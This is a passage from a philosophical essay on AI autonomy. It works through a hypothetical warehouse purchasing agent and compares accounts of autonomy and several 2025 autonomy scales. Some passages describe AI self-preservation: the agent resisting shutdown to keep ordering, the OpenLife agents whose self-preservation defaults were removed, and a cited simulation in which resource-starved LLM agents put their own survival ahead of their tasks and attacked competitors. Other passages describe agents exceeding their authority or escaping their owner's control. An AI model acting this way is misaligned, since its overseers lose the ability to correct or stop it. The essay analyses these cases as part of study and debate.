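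Beth's case shows that being able to question one's values isn't quite enough for autonomy. She can still question hers, but the brainwashers removed every value that might have led her to a different answer. A process seems more like education if it leaves the student with several things she cares about. Training that left an agent caring only about supply would resemble the dean's project, even if it overwrote no existing values. It would be closer to an upbringing if the agent also came to care about honesty and the packers' safety, and could act on those concerns against its assigned goal, though few owners would want to buy such an agent to order tape.

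Time could also make a difference. After the brainwashing, Beth might spend twenty years meeting new people and rethinking her life, and eventually hold her values for reasons of her own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil tie authenticity to this kind of history, in which an agent's actions come to reflect what it has experienced and learned as an individual. They don't consider a self-driving laboratory authentic, although it designs its own experiments, because people still prescribe what it does and how. By August, the warehouse agent's history affects which suppliers it trusts, but in the base case it hasn't affected what the agent wants.

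### How the conditions fit together

Formosa, in comparing robots and humans, says that theories of personal autonomy typically have two kinds of condition. Competency conditions list what an agent must be able to do, such as reflect critically on its values, adopt ends and imagine being otherwise. They also include attitudes such as self-respect and trust in one's own judgment. Authenticity conditions require that the agent's values be its own, and not the result of manipulation, oppression or coercion. Reflection and responsiveness to reasons are competencies, while Mele's requirement concerns authenticity. Since the two kinds are separate, improving an agent's reasoning can't by itself answer an objection to how it acquired its values.

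He also separates procedural theories, such as Frankfurt's, from substantive ones, which require an autonomous agent to act on the right values or norms. Critics of procedural theories often cite a 1950s housewife who sincerely endorses the view that a wife should obey her husband, because her upbringing left her unable to see that it is false. Substantive theorists can say she isn't autonomous because the norm is false, but then they have to show which norms are true. Hooker and Kim's theory is substantive in its results, although they try to derive ethics from the form of reasoning alone.

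The table applies the main views to Beth and to the warehouse agent.

| | Beth after the brainwashing | The agent in the base case | The agent if it decided against supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous only if it wants to keep its goal | Autonomous, if it wants its new goal to move it |
| Dworkin | Probably not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous, if its reflection met his constraints |
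| Hooker and Kim | Depends on the action | Depends on the action | Depends on its reasons for the change |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

Machine autonomy, in Formosa's account, is much simpler. It is operational autonomy, and a machine has more of it the more situations it can handle. He sees an overlap with human autonomy, since people and machines both gain autonomy by taking on significant choices and lose it by handing them over. But a machine can gain autonomy without a person losing any. His example is Sally, an elderly woman who can't move around by herself and has a robot that makes her tea. If she had to steer it across the room by remote control, she would make more of the decisions but have less time to read her novel, which is what she wants to do. Letting the robot find its own way increases its machine autonomy and her human autonomy.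 The warehouse owner may benefit in the same way when she stops choosing tape suppliers.

Formosa says that concerns about manipulation apply only to human autonomy. He is probably right about the social robots he was discussing, which have narrow abilities. The warehouse agent is a harder case because a rival could send it persuasive messages until it abandoned supply in favor of freight prices. For the owner, this would be a security failure. It would also violate the agent's autonomy only if the agent already had values of its own, and on Hakli and Mäkelä's view it had none.

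## The case that only self-maintaining systems are autonomous

A yeast cell builds and repairs itself, but the warehouse agent doesn't. People made the agent, its owner pays for its servers, and a technician replaces any disk that fails. Some theoretical biologists, and philosophers who draw on their work, think this difference matters more than how well the agent reasons or where it got its values. In their view, a system governs itself only if its own activity keeps it in existence, because otherwise there is no self to do the governing.

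### How a cell makes itself

Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, developed this view in the early 1970s. They called self-production "autopoiesis", and Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, treat autonomy as the central feature of living organization. Scientists had usually defined life by its ingredients or by a list of typical features such as growth and metabolism, as Randall Beer explains in *A Factory that Makes Itself*. Maturana and Varela looked instead at how the parts of a living thing depend on one another. In a yeast cell, the dependence runs in a loop:

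1. Sugar and other nutrients enter through the membrane around the cell.
2. Enzymes inside the cell turn the nutrients into new molecules, which replace worn-out parts of the membrane and of the cell's machinery for making enzymes.
3. The membrane holds the enzymes together, so the reactions can continue.

A system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes that produce components which regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit. In a cell, for example, enzymes keep the membrane from decaying, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) illustrates the idea with a computer model of a minimal case. In 2007, researchers still disagreed about whether such a simulation could itself be autopoietic.

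A welding robot in a car factory makes car bodies, not welding robots. Its welding won't replace a bolt that it loses, and it is still the same robot after standing idle for a month. According to the 1974 paper, such machines are not autonomous because "their realization and permanence as unities is not related to their operation".

Varela later looked for a broader condition that could also cover systems that don't produce their parts chemically. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), he proposed that every autonomous system is organizationally closed, meaning that its processes depend on one another to keep going and together make the system recognizable as a unit. A closed system can still need things from outside, as the yeast cell needs sugar.

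*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) gives a more exact version. Every process in the system must depend on at least one other process in the system. The processes must also be precarious, meaning that each would tend to run down without the rest of the network. A cycle of chemical reactions meets the first condition, closure, if each reaction supplies something that another needs. But Di Paolo and Iizuka doubt that such a cycle behaves or acts as a cell does, because it doesn't build itself a physical boundary.

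A tornado also keeps its shape for a while through its own motion. According to *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), it organizes itself but lacks organizational closure. In 2006, Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno suggested explaining the difference by counting the constraints a system generates on its parts. A self-organizing system needs to generate only one large-scale constraint, such as the tornado's funnel, whereas an autonomous system generates more and more. That makes the gap between the tornado and the cell look more like a large difference of degree than a difference of kind.

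### Behavioral and constitutive autonomy

Froese and colleagues wanted to know whether the artificial agents of 2007 were more autonomous than those of the early 1990s. They found that researchers in artificial life, who try to build or simulate lifelike systems, had no agreed definition of autonomy. So they sorted the existing definitions into two groups.

Behavioral autonomy concerns what a system does, such as working without human intervention, pursuing goals or coping with disturbances. A system can have it even if a designer decided what the system is. Most robotics definitions are behavioral, and under them a robot and an animal differ only in degree. Constitutive autonomy requires that the system's own activity make it a distinct unit.

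Froese and colleagues complain that many artificial agents qualify as autonomous almost trivially under behavioral definitions. The constitutive requirement is more precise, but it excludes almost everything except organisms. If we accept it, we could learn nothing about autonomy from most research on artificial agents.

They tried to keep both by treating them as two dimensions of one concept. The behavioral dimension clearly has degrees, although terms like "flexible" were still too vague to measure. They mentioned that stability could be measured by timing how long a system takes to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. The constitutive dimension is harder to grade because Varela had insisted that a system is either autopoietic or not. They countered with Mark Bickhard's view that a system is autonomous to the degree that it actively contributes to its own persistence.

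Systems can be placed on a ladder that runs from negative feedback through homeostasis to autopoiesis. A thermostat is on the bottom rung because it corrects a room's temperature but does nothing to maintain itself. A homeostatic system keeps its own internal conditions within limits, as a human body does with its temperature, and an autopoietic system maintains its whole organization. Requiring self-maintenance answers the objection that a thermostat would count as autonomous better than requiring learning does, because a thermostat that learned when people were at home would still be on the bottom rung.

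They also propose that the two kinds of autonomy are aspects of life. An organism keeps itself in existence, which gives its behavior something to succeed or fail at. Sugar, for example, is food only for something that would fall apart without it. Robotics researchers usually leave out self-maintenance. They instead stipulate that a simulated agent "dies" when, say, its energy reaches zero, and then study how it behaves. Froese and colleagues call such an agent constitutively autonomous "by definition only". Randall Beer, who had defended the method, admitted in 1997 that it was somewhat artificial, because an animal's behavior depends so closely on how its body maintains itself.

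This is more a research program than a finished theory, and Froese and colleagues present it as a first step. They still used it to conclude that artificial agents had become more autonomous in behavior, but that very little of the research had tried to make them produce their own identity.

### What makes a goal one's own

Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, appeals to the role of the body to answer a question about goals. He begins by noting that roboticists ask whether a machine can cope with unpredictable events "without recourse to an outside designer, operator or controller", while philosophers object that the machine doesn't choose its own goals.

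Haselager thinks roboticists can ignore this objection, as can mechanistically inclined philosophers, who regard free will as an illusion and don't believe that even adult humans really choose. The debate therefore reaches an impasse, and he proposes a third question, about what makes a goal an agent's own, whether or not the agent chose it.

He answers that a goal belongs to a system if it matters to the system's own success or failure. A robot's goal meets this condition when it comes from the robot's body and control system continuously working together to maintain homeostasis. A robot that regulates its energy level has a goal of its own in this sense, even though it isn't free to ignore that goal. Similarly, people don't choose to be hungry, but a hungry person's desire for food is plainly their own.

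This view avoids the regress about first goals, because a living body has needs before it chooses anything, and no other agent has to assign them. It also avoids a problem with Hakli and Mäkelä's definition, by which a baby's aversion to pain seems to be compelled. For Haselager, that aversion is one of the clearest examples of a goal that is the baby's own.

Luck and d'Inverno called their tyre-fitting robot autonomous because its motivations produced all its goals. By Haselager's test, however, recharging the battery is the robot's own goal but fitting tyres isn't, because the robot would be no worse off if it never fitted another tyre.

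Because someone still programmed the robot to recharge, Haselager suggests having the designer do less. In evolutionary robotics, engineers generate many controllers, keep the ones that work best, vary them and repeat, so nobody writes the resulting behavior by hand. He suggests evolving the body along with the controller, and eventually adding autopoiesis to homeostasis. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have similarly proposed soft robots that could sense and repair cuts in their own skin. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their hope that such a robot's basic goals "would be organically discovered".

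Di Paolo and Iizuka are stricter. They consider it loose usage to call a robot autonomous merely because it recharges itself, and they argue that a system whose identity a designer has fully specified can only follow the laws in its design, however well it adapts. They leave open the possibility of artificial autonomy, but say a designer would have to set up the right conditions and let an autonomous system form itself, which needn't involve copying a cell's chemistry.

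### Survival and ownership

Haselager's account works well for food and energy but less well for most of what people care about. For example, one prisoner might break stones all day because the guards won't feed him otherwise, while another refuses to eat in protest against the government that jailed her. His work comes directly from the effort to stay alive, and her protest endangers her life. Yet most people would say the protest is her own goal and breaking stones is the guards' goal.

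Haselager could reply that only eating is the first prisoner's own goal, and that breaking stones is a means somebody forced on him. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the protest. He could also say that the protester's political goals grew over many years out of simpler needs for safety and company. But the same might be true of any goal a person has, including one that a hypnotist built on their fear of being alone.

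Chanet and Eubelen (2019), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents?*, use four real-life cases to argue that autonomy is not the same as self-maintenance or organizational closure, and can sometimes violate both. A defender of the self-maintenance view could answer that people maintain more than their bodies. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, discusses whether habits might be autonomous identities beyond the organism. A habit survives by being exercised and fades when it isn't, so in a way it sustains itself. On this reading, a hunger striker maintains a way of life at her body's expense. The reply is plausible, but a defender who uses it can no longer say that goals have to come from the body's needs.

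Mele's example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth, is a further problem for this view. The brainwashers changed Beth's values but not her metabolism, so she maintains herself exactly as Ann does. If Beth's devotion to philosophy isn't her own, a lack of self-maintenance can't be the reason. Self-maintenance seems better suited to explaining why things can go well or badly for a creature at all, since it doesn't determine which of a complicated creature's goals are its own.

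Self-maintenance would still be important if nothing could have goals of its own without it. Bruiger (2021) takes this view in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*. He argues that things matter to organisms because their lives depend precariously on their surroundings, and that an AI that isn't an artificial organism has only its creators' intelligence, as a tool does. But every agent we know well is alive, so it is hard to tell whether life is necessary for having goals or has only accompanied them so far.

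### Software that pays its own way

Large language models (LLMs), which most current AI agents run on, do badly by these standards. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) reports that Barandiaran and Almendros tested them in 2025 against three conditions for autonomous agency. A system must mark itself off as an individual, act by its own norms, and be the source of its interactions more than its surroundings are. The paper concludes that LLMs lack autonomy in this sense.

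*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that, without an external signal, an LLM can't tell whether its output is a success. That is too strong if it means an agent can't check its work, since the warehouse agent can compare an order with the stock records and correct the order. A better argument is that someone else set the standard the agent checks against.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tried to give LLM agents a stake in their own survival. Six agents ran on the open internet with no assigned task and a fixed monthly budget. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. At first the software woke one agent every five minutes, and that agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents set it themselves. Over about twelve weeks,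 the agents rewrote the files that described who they were and how they should act, changed strategy when money ran short, and earned their first outside income.

Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created life or full autonomy. People opened the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. The researchers had also removed or reversed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. They wrote the rule that bankrupt agents die, so these deaths resemble the stipulated deaths that Froese and colleagues described, although the money was real.

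In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a further step, in which an AI system earns enough to cover its running costs and keeps operating without ongoing human involvement. They wrote in April 2026 that existing agents typically still depended on resources from a human operator.

Suppose the warehouse agent took this step. The owner pays it a commission on what it saves her, and it uses the money to rent computing time. It also fixes faults in its own code. Its purchasing pays for the computing that makes the purchasing possible, so these processes form a loop. The agent still needs electricity and a paying customer, but a cell also depends on something outside itself, such as sugar.

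It is less clear whether the agent is precarious. If the money runs out, the agent stops, but its code could stay intact on a disk and run again a year later, whereas most cells that stop working soon fall apart. But dried baker's yeast can also stay almost inactive in a packet for a year and revive in warm water.

Bruiger also contrasts an animal, whose cells maintain themselves, with a self-repairing machine, whose parts might not be able to. This separates the agent from a dog but not from a yeast cell, whose enzymes don't repair themselves either. A more telling difference is that the yeast cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, whereas the agent rents processors that other people designed and built. The membrane is also the cell's boundary, while the agent ends wherever its software, accounts and permissions happen to end.

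*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a split among theorists, and the answer in this case depends on which side one takes. Those who tie autonomy to metabolism would say the agent is not autonomous. Those who care more about organization than chemistry accept some synthetic forms of self-maintenance and might call the agent partly autonomous. *Glamour muscles* (2023) goes further, arguing that a program that continually renegotiates its own design and integrity could be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. The second group has the better case if the theory is about how processes depend on one another, as Varela's broader definition suggests. But even by that definition, an agent that only pays its bills and patches its code does a small part of what a cell does.

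### The warehouse agent's stake in its work

In the base case, the agent has no constitutive autonomy. It doesn't produce itself, and if the tape runs out, the owner loses money but the agent is no worse off. The agent still lacks constitutive autonomy when it has to wait for her clicks in variant (a), and when her control is removed in variant (b), since being hard to switch off isn't the same as maintaining oneself. Variant (c) came closest to goal autonomy, but the agent lacks constitutive autonomy there too, because a complete record of freight prices does nothing to maintain it.

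The base-case agent might still try to avoid being switched off, because it can't order tape while it is off. It would then be preserving itself to keep tape in supply, whereas an organism looks for supplies in order to preserve itself.

The agent that lives on commission is more like the organism. If staying solvent has become its final goal, not just a rule its maker added, then supplying the warehouse is only a way to earn money, and it would have reason to neglect the tape if a freight-data company paid better. Masumori and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which LLM agents that were short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors.

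Bruiger expects conflicts like this, and warns that we could lose control by wanting to automate everything. Riegler (2008) predicts in *The paradox of autonomy* that people won't be able to instruct genuinely autonomous machines, because the machines' goals will be completely independent of ours. The purchasing clerk is a counterexample. He maintained himself as thoroughly as any organism does, yet he followed the owner's instructions for years because she paid him.

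## The case that autonomy is relative to someone and comes in degrees

The purchasing clerk answered to the owner for what he bought and how much he spent, but not for his evening classes, and he didn't answer to the suppliers at all. On a relational view of autonomy, we can't say whether the clerk or the warehouse agent is autonomous without specifying from whom, about what and how far.

### From whom and about what

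The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi has defended this view since the 1990s. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he called autonomy relational and distinguished between autonomy from stimuli and autonomy from other agents. His *Autonomy for AGI* (2012), a short commentary on a review of AI architectures, restates the idea. A system is autonomous from its physical environment if it pursues goals rather than just responding to sensor input. It is autonomous from its social environment to the extent that it acts independently of others who could influence, control or exploit it.

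By this distinction, the thermostat is autonomous from the householder about timing, since she doesn't tell it when to switch the heating on. But it isn't autonomous from the room, whose temperature determines every switch it makes. The warehouse agent is more autonomous from its environment. When a port closes, the closure alone doesn't determine whether the agent renegotiates a contract, looks for another supplier or waits.

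An agent can also be autonomous from someone in one respect but not in another. Castelfranchi mentions autonomy in skills, perception, planning, resources and permission to act. The warehouse agent is autonomous from the owner in planning, but not in signing a lease. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) connect this with dependence. For a given goal and a resource needed to achieve it, an agent is either autonomous from others or dependent on them. The warehouse agent depends on the owner for money and on the suppliers for tape, but it depends on neither to decide which order to place.

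In a commentary published alongside Castelfranchi's, Antonio Chella describes Ecobot, a robot that searches for insects and converts them into energy to refuel itself. Ecobot is autonomous from people in getting its energy, unlike the warehouse agent, even though the warehouse agent can do far more.

Castelfranchi considers two dimensions of autonomy crucial. One is goal autonomy, which the warehouse agent lacks in the base case. The other is autonomy in believing. An agent has this if it can draw on its own sources of information and use evidence to resist what others tell it. If a supplier claims never to have delivered late, the warehouse agent can check the records for March. It has less autonomy about the stock count, because it has to trust whoever counted.

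On this account, an engineer who calls an agent autonomous and a philosopher such as Totschnig who denies it can both be right. The engineer means that the agent is autonomous from its operator about each step, and Totschnig means that it isn't autonomous from anyone about its final goal. But the relational account makes autonomy look like mere independence, which isn't obviously self-government. A wanton alone on an island takes orders from nobody, yet he never considers which of his desires to act on. Castelfranchi's goal autonomy partly meets this objection because it requires motives of one's own as well as freedom from orders, but it doesn't require the agent to examine those motives.

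Theories that define autonomy only by what is inside the agent have a converse problem. Luck and d'Inverno, for example, call any agent with motivations autonomous. In 1999, the computer scientist Marcus Huber objected in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* that an outside force could completely dominate an agent's motivations and the agent would still meet their definition.

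### Three meanings of "not directly commanded"

The four-step argument that the warehouse agent is autonomous relied on the premise that nobody directly commands its control unit. This premise can mean at least three things, depending on whom the agent is supposed to be autonomous from and about what.

It can mean that nobody commanded this particular step. That is true of every order in the base case, but arguably false in variant (a), where the owner's click may count as a command.

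It can mean that the agent has no instruction at all. That is false in the base case and in variant (b), since both agents are still carrying out the instruction of 1 January. It was true of the OpenLife agents, although people wrote the rules under which those agents went bankrupt.

Or it can mean that nobody retains authority over the agent. Only variant (b) meets this condition. In the base case the owner could change the agent's task tomorrow, even if she never does.

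The argument works only if its premises use "without direct command" in the same sense. If the phrase refers to particular steps, the premise about the warehouse agent is true, but philosophers will dispute the premise that acting without direct command is enough for autonomy. If it refers to retained authority, the second premise requires more for autonomy and is perhaps more plausible, but the first is false of the agent in the base case.

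*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) gives a stricter account of what counts as an instruction. The message must come from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, direct the agent to act, and call for action now. A supplier's demand for early payment doesn't count because the supplier has no authority over the agent. The owner's grumbling to a packer about late deliveries doesn't count, even if the agent reads it, because she isn't telling the agent to do anything. A rule she adopted months ago doesn't count either, since in Ferreira's words a standing rule "authorizes but does not command".

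These conditions don't quite settle the status of the January instruction, which called for immediate action and a year of further action. One could treat the year as a single task that the owner commanded, or treat the instruction as a standing rule under which the agent acts on its own initiative. The second reading seems closer to what Ferreira intends, because he counts behavior as self-initiated when it occurs later and serves a standing commitment.

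His notion of a command can also include actions the owner didn't choose. If she forwards a complaint about a broken pallet and writes "Handle this", whatever the agent does in response is commanded.

### An agent with no principal

None of this affects whether an agent is autonomous in Ferreira's sense, because he defines autonomy by authority alone. For him, a mandate is a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf, including its goals, scope, duration and limits. The principal creates it by authorizing the agent and can revoke it. An agent is "delegated" if it is under a mandate and autonomous if it is not. An autonomous agent's goals can have any origin. It may have generated them, had them from the start, or received them from someone who then gave up all authority over how it pursues them.

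The warehouse agent in the base case is therefore delegated, not autonomous. Ferreira says the same of a self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip. He grants that such a car may be self-sufficient in operation, but he regards this as a feature of behavior that delegated and autonomous agents can share. He could therefore accept that the warehouse agent selects its own actions without being commanded, and still deny that this makes it autonomous.

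In variant (b), the owner can no longer redirect the agent or withdraw its task, so the agent is autonomous even though it still pursues the goal she gave it. In variant (c), the agent pursues a goal of its own, but she can still control it, so it remains delegated and its purchases of freight data exceed its authority. Totschnig would reverse both verdicts if the agent in variant (c) had concluded that supply wasn't worth pursuing.

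Ferreira's definition also excludes thermostats. Ferreira first asks whether a system is an agent, and only then about its mandate. An agent must have standing intentions, perceive its situation, appraise what matters in it, select behavior under constraints, and revise itself in response to feedback. A thermostat doesn't appraise anything, so it isn't an agent and can't become an autonomous one, even if its owner forgets about it completely.

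The original use of "autonomy" for Greek cities is a good precedent for tying autonomy to authority. A city could become autonomous when an empire lost the power to overrule it, even if the city's laws stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the citizens could already make laws, while the agent in variant (b) may be unable to question its goal. If so, the agent is no longer under its owner's rule but still doesn't govern itself.

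The definition is also all or nothing, so it is awkward to apply to anyone with more than one role. The clerk worked under an authorization that the owner could withdraw. If that made him a delegated agent, he was also one at his evening classes, unless we specify what the delegation covered, as Castelfranchi's account requires. This matters less for the warehouse agent, which has only one job.

### Whether an unused off switch matters

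If the agent is autonomous in variant (b) but not in the base case, a power the owner never used seems to change what the agent is.

Ferreira would say that an off switch alone doesn't stop an agent from being autonomous. He distinguishes the principal, who authorizes an agent, from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. One person may be both, like the woman in the warehouse example. If she gave up every power except cutting the electricity, she would still own the agent, but Ferreira would call it autonomous. In the base case, the agent is delegated because she can also revoke or change its task.

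This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Someone who can switch an agent off can threaten to do so unless it changes suppliers, and an agent whose goal is to keep the warehouse supplied has a reason to comply. She would then keep much of the authority she had supposedly given up.

The powers to redirect and revoke can go unused too, so the original puzzle remains. One answer is that a thing's relations can change while the thing stays the same. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth, even if she hasn't heard the news and nothing in her body or mind has changed. In the same way, the agent could become autonomous from the owner when she loses control of it. This removes the apparent paradox, but it also means that we can't infer from this kind of autonomy how the agent reasons or whether it has a will of its own.

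Another answer is that the two agents differ in what they would do if the owner objected. If she wrote in May to forbid a certain carrier, the base-case agent would stop using it and the agent in variant (b) would keep using it. That difference is real even if she never writes, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. But it may not be a difference in the agents themselves. Both might run the same software and obey any message with the right password, and the agent in variant (b) would ignore the owner only because she has lost the password.

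If she finds the slip behind a filing cabinet in October, either the agent stops being autonomous that afternoon or it never was, because she had the authority all along but couldn't use it. Ferreira's definition gives some support to each answer. He treats a mandate as what the agent is entitled to do, and losing a password doesn't change that. But he also says that the principal must be able to revoke the mandate, so variant (b) counts as autonomous only if "able" refers to effective power. The agent is more clearly autonomous if it runs on machines that nobody can ever reach.

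An unused power can also affect behavior. An employee whose manager could read his messages may write them more carefully, even if she never looks. Similarly, a warehouse agent that accounts for the owner's power to narrow its permissions may avoid orders that would alarm her, so its purchases would differ from those in variant (b). The example excludes this effect by assuming that the agent places the same orders for the same reasons in both variants. On that assumption, losing the switch changes the owner's position far more than it changes the agent. She can no longer correct a mistake, which is a good reason to describe the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that the agent in variant (b) governs itself any better.

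### Boden's three aspects of control

Retained authority concerns people outside the agent, but the philosopher Michael Wheeler begins with the agent's control over itself in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. He notes that an agent can have this control without controlling everything that affects it. A skilled soccer player can't control the wind but can use it to score from a free kick. Following Daniel Dennett, Wheeler adds that one can sometimes control a self-controlling thing through its circumstances without undermining its autonomy. A tape supplier who discovers that the warehouse agent favors punctual firms can win its orders by delivering on time. The supplier influences the agent only through the agent's own way of judging suppliers.

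Wheeler builds on a 1996 analysis by Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, who identified three aspects of control that matter for autonomy, each of which comes in degrees.

For Boden, autonomy depends partly on how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behavior. Two agents that start out identical can respond differently to the same event if they have learned from different pasts, and she thinks this gives them a kind of individuality. If two warehouses began using identical copies of an agent in January, the copies might rate different carriers as unreliable by August. Russell and Norvig's test measures something similar, namely how far an agent relies on its designer's knowledge.

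For Boden, autonomy also depends on how far those mechanisms are self-generated rather than imposed by an external designer. By self-generated she means self-organized, where parts following only local rules produce order without a central plan. In Craig Reynolds's 1987 computer simulation of flocking, each virtual bird stays neither too close to its neighbors nor too far from them, and matches their speed. The birds form a flock that holds together around obstacles, although none of the rules is about the flock as a whole. Wheeler says self-organization can't be enough for autonomy, because slime molds and some chemical reactions exhibit it too.

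The warehouse agent is hard to place on this dimension. If it runs on a neural network, nobody wrote its purchasing strategy by hand. But engineers chose the training that produced the strategy, and they may have rewarded the agent for this sort of purchasing.

The remaining aspect is how far the agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and selectively change them. This resembles the philosophical accounts that appeal to higher-order desires, but Boden treats it as one dimension among three. The base-case agent can notice that it has relied too heavily on old delivery records and start weighting recent ones more, but it doesn't examine the goal those records serve.

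Wheeler treats the three aspects as axes of an "autonomy space", in which an entity is more autonomous the higher it scores on each. He doesn't think the three are enough for full autonomy, by which he means the kind a superintelligent machine would need before its self-generated goals could diverge radically from ours. On his view, a fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence.

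This addition brings back difficult questions, such as what makes a plan the agent's own and whether planning a life requires consciousness. Wheeler suggests approaching them through a more tractable one. Philosophers often say that autonomous people's lives are governed by a set of "pro-attitudes", which are the values, desires and beliefs that express approval or preference. The more tractable question is whether an AI could add new pro-attitudes to its governing set based on evidence. Niker, Reiner and Felsen have argued that the human brain does this through a form of Bayesian inference, which adjusts the strength of existing attitudes as evidence comes in. AI researchers have used Bayesian methods for decades.

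The suggestion makes machine autonomy seem less remote, but the difficulty remains. An agent can use Bayesian inference to work out how confident to be that cheap tape splits, but this doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to care about the packers who have to reseal the boxes. To revise a value this way, an agent would need some idea of what counts as evidence for it, and philosophers disagree about that.

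The warehouse agent has a plan for the year but not a life-plan, because the owner chose the year and its purpose. In variant (c), the agent comes closer to having a life-plan if it dropped supply because of something it had learned. Variants (a) and (b) occupy the same point in autonomy space as the base case, because neither the owner's click nor her loss of control changes the agent's inner mechanisms.

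Wheeler also recognizes a milder kind of autonomy, which a system has when people hand over significant control to it within some domain. He says a car that had to consult a human before it classified an object or acted wouldn't be autonomous even in this sense. By that standard, the agent in variant (a) is at best barely autonomous, while the agent in the base case clearly qualifies.

### Four scales and one agent

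Several groups published autonomy scales for AI agents in 2025. Some of the scales rate how much control people have ceded, and others rate what the system can do for itself. This difference corresponds to Wheeler's two kinds of autonomy and helps explain why the scales give such different results.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's text has no effect on what the program does next. At the next level, the model chooses between branches of the program, and at the one above that, it decides which function to run and with what inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue and what to do next, but it picks from functions that people supplied. A "fully autonomous" agent writes new code and runs it.

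Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, which is operator at level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and, at level 5, observer. They illustrate all five with the same agent, the same tools and the same request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 2 the user can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 she can only comment and ask for changes. At level 4 the agent contacts her only when it needs a password, a sign-off or help with an obstacle it can't get past. At level 5 she can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but she can't give it any input.

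Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their version runs from A.0, where the system depends entirely on its principal, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. They rate a Waymo car at A.4. They put both the Go program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model with access to tools, at A.3. Claude can do far more kinds of work than AlphaGo, but they rate generality on a separate scale.

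*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of autonomy that Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that others set, one at level 2 also adapts to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 develops its own objectives. The paper reserves "fully autonomous" for a level 3 system without responsible human oversight.

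Applying the published descriptions to the warehouse agent gives the following results.

| Scale | What it measures | Base case | Variant (a): owner approves each order | Variant (b): owner can't stop it | Variant (c): agent drops supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the model controls in the program | Multi-step or fully autonomous | Same as base case | Same as base case | Same as base case |
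| Feng and colleagues | How little the user is involved | Between levels 4 and 5 | Level 4 or lower | Level 5 or beyond | Between levels 4 and 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How little the principal oversees | A.4 | A.3 at most | A.5 | A.4 |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Who sets the objectives, and whether the system adapts | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

### Why the scales disagree

The largest disagreement is about variants (b) and (c). Losing the owner's control moves the agent up Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale but leaves it at level 2 for Adewumi and colleagues. Acquiring a goal of its own moves it up Adewumi and colleagues' scale but not Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. On the relational account, this is because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure independence from the principal's oversight, while Zeigler's top level concerns independence from whoever sets the objectives. For Mitchell and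 colleagues, autonomy depends largely on how far the model can go beyond the functions its developers supplied, which is the same in all four cases.

Adewumi and colleagues do consider oversight when they define full autonomy. The agent in variant (b) has no oversight but has an assigned goal, while the agent in variant (c) has its own goal but an owner who can still stop it. An agent with its own goal and no oversight would be fully autonomous. The agent in variant (c) might be fully autonomous too if its owner never looked at what it was doing, since being able to intervene without paying attention is hardly responsible oversight.

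Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate goals on a separate scale of "goal complexity". At its top level, GC.5, an agent can generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones. But whether an agent sets its own goals seems to be a different question from how complex those goals are. An agent could freely choose the simple goal of keeping a list of freight prices, and a government could assign an AI the very complex goal of setting a country's interest rates.

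Other differences come from the wording of a single scale. The warehouse agent might write and run a small program to forecast demand. In Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels, creating and executing new code is enough for full autonomy, so the agent reaches the top level. Elsewhere they describe fully autonomous systems as ones that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that wording, the agent falls short of full autonomy if its permissions still bind the code it writes.

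Mitchell et al. and Adewumi et al. both argue, in papers with nearly identical titles, that nobody should build fully autonomous AI, but they object to different systems. If an agent could write any code, without constraints, to pursue a goal its owner had fixed, Mitchell et al. would consider it fully autonomous, while Adewumi et al. would place it only at level 2.

The base case falls between two of Feng and colleagues' levels because the warehouse agent meets only one of the two conditions for level 5. It does not need its user, but the owner could still change its task, and level 5 leaves the user no way to get involved except the off switch. Variant (b) is beyond the end of the scale, because even a level 5 agent has an off switch.

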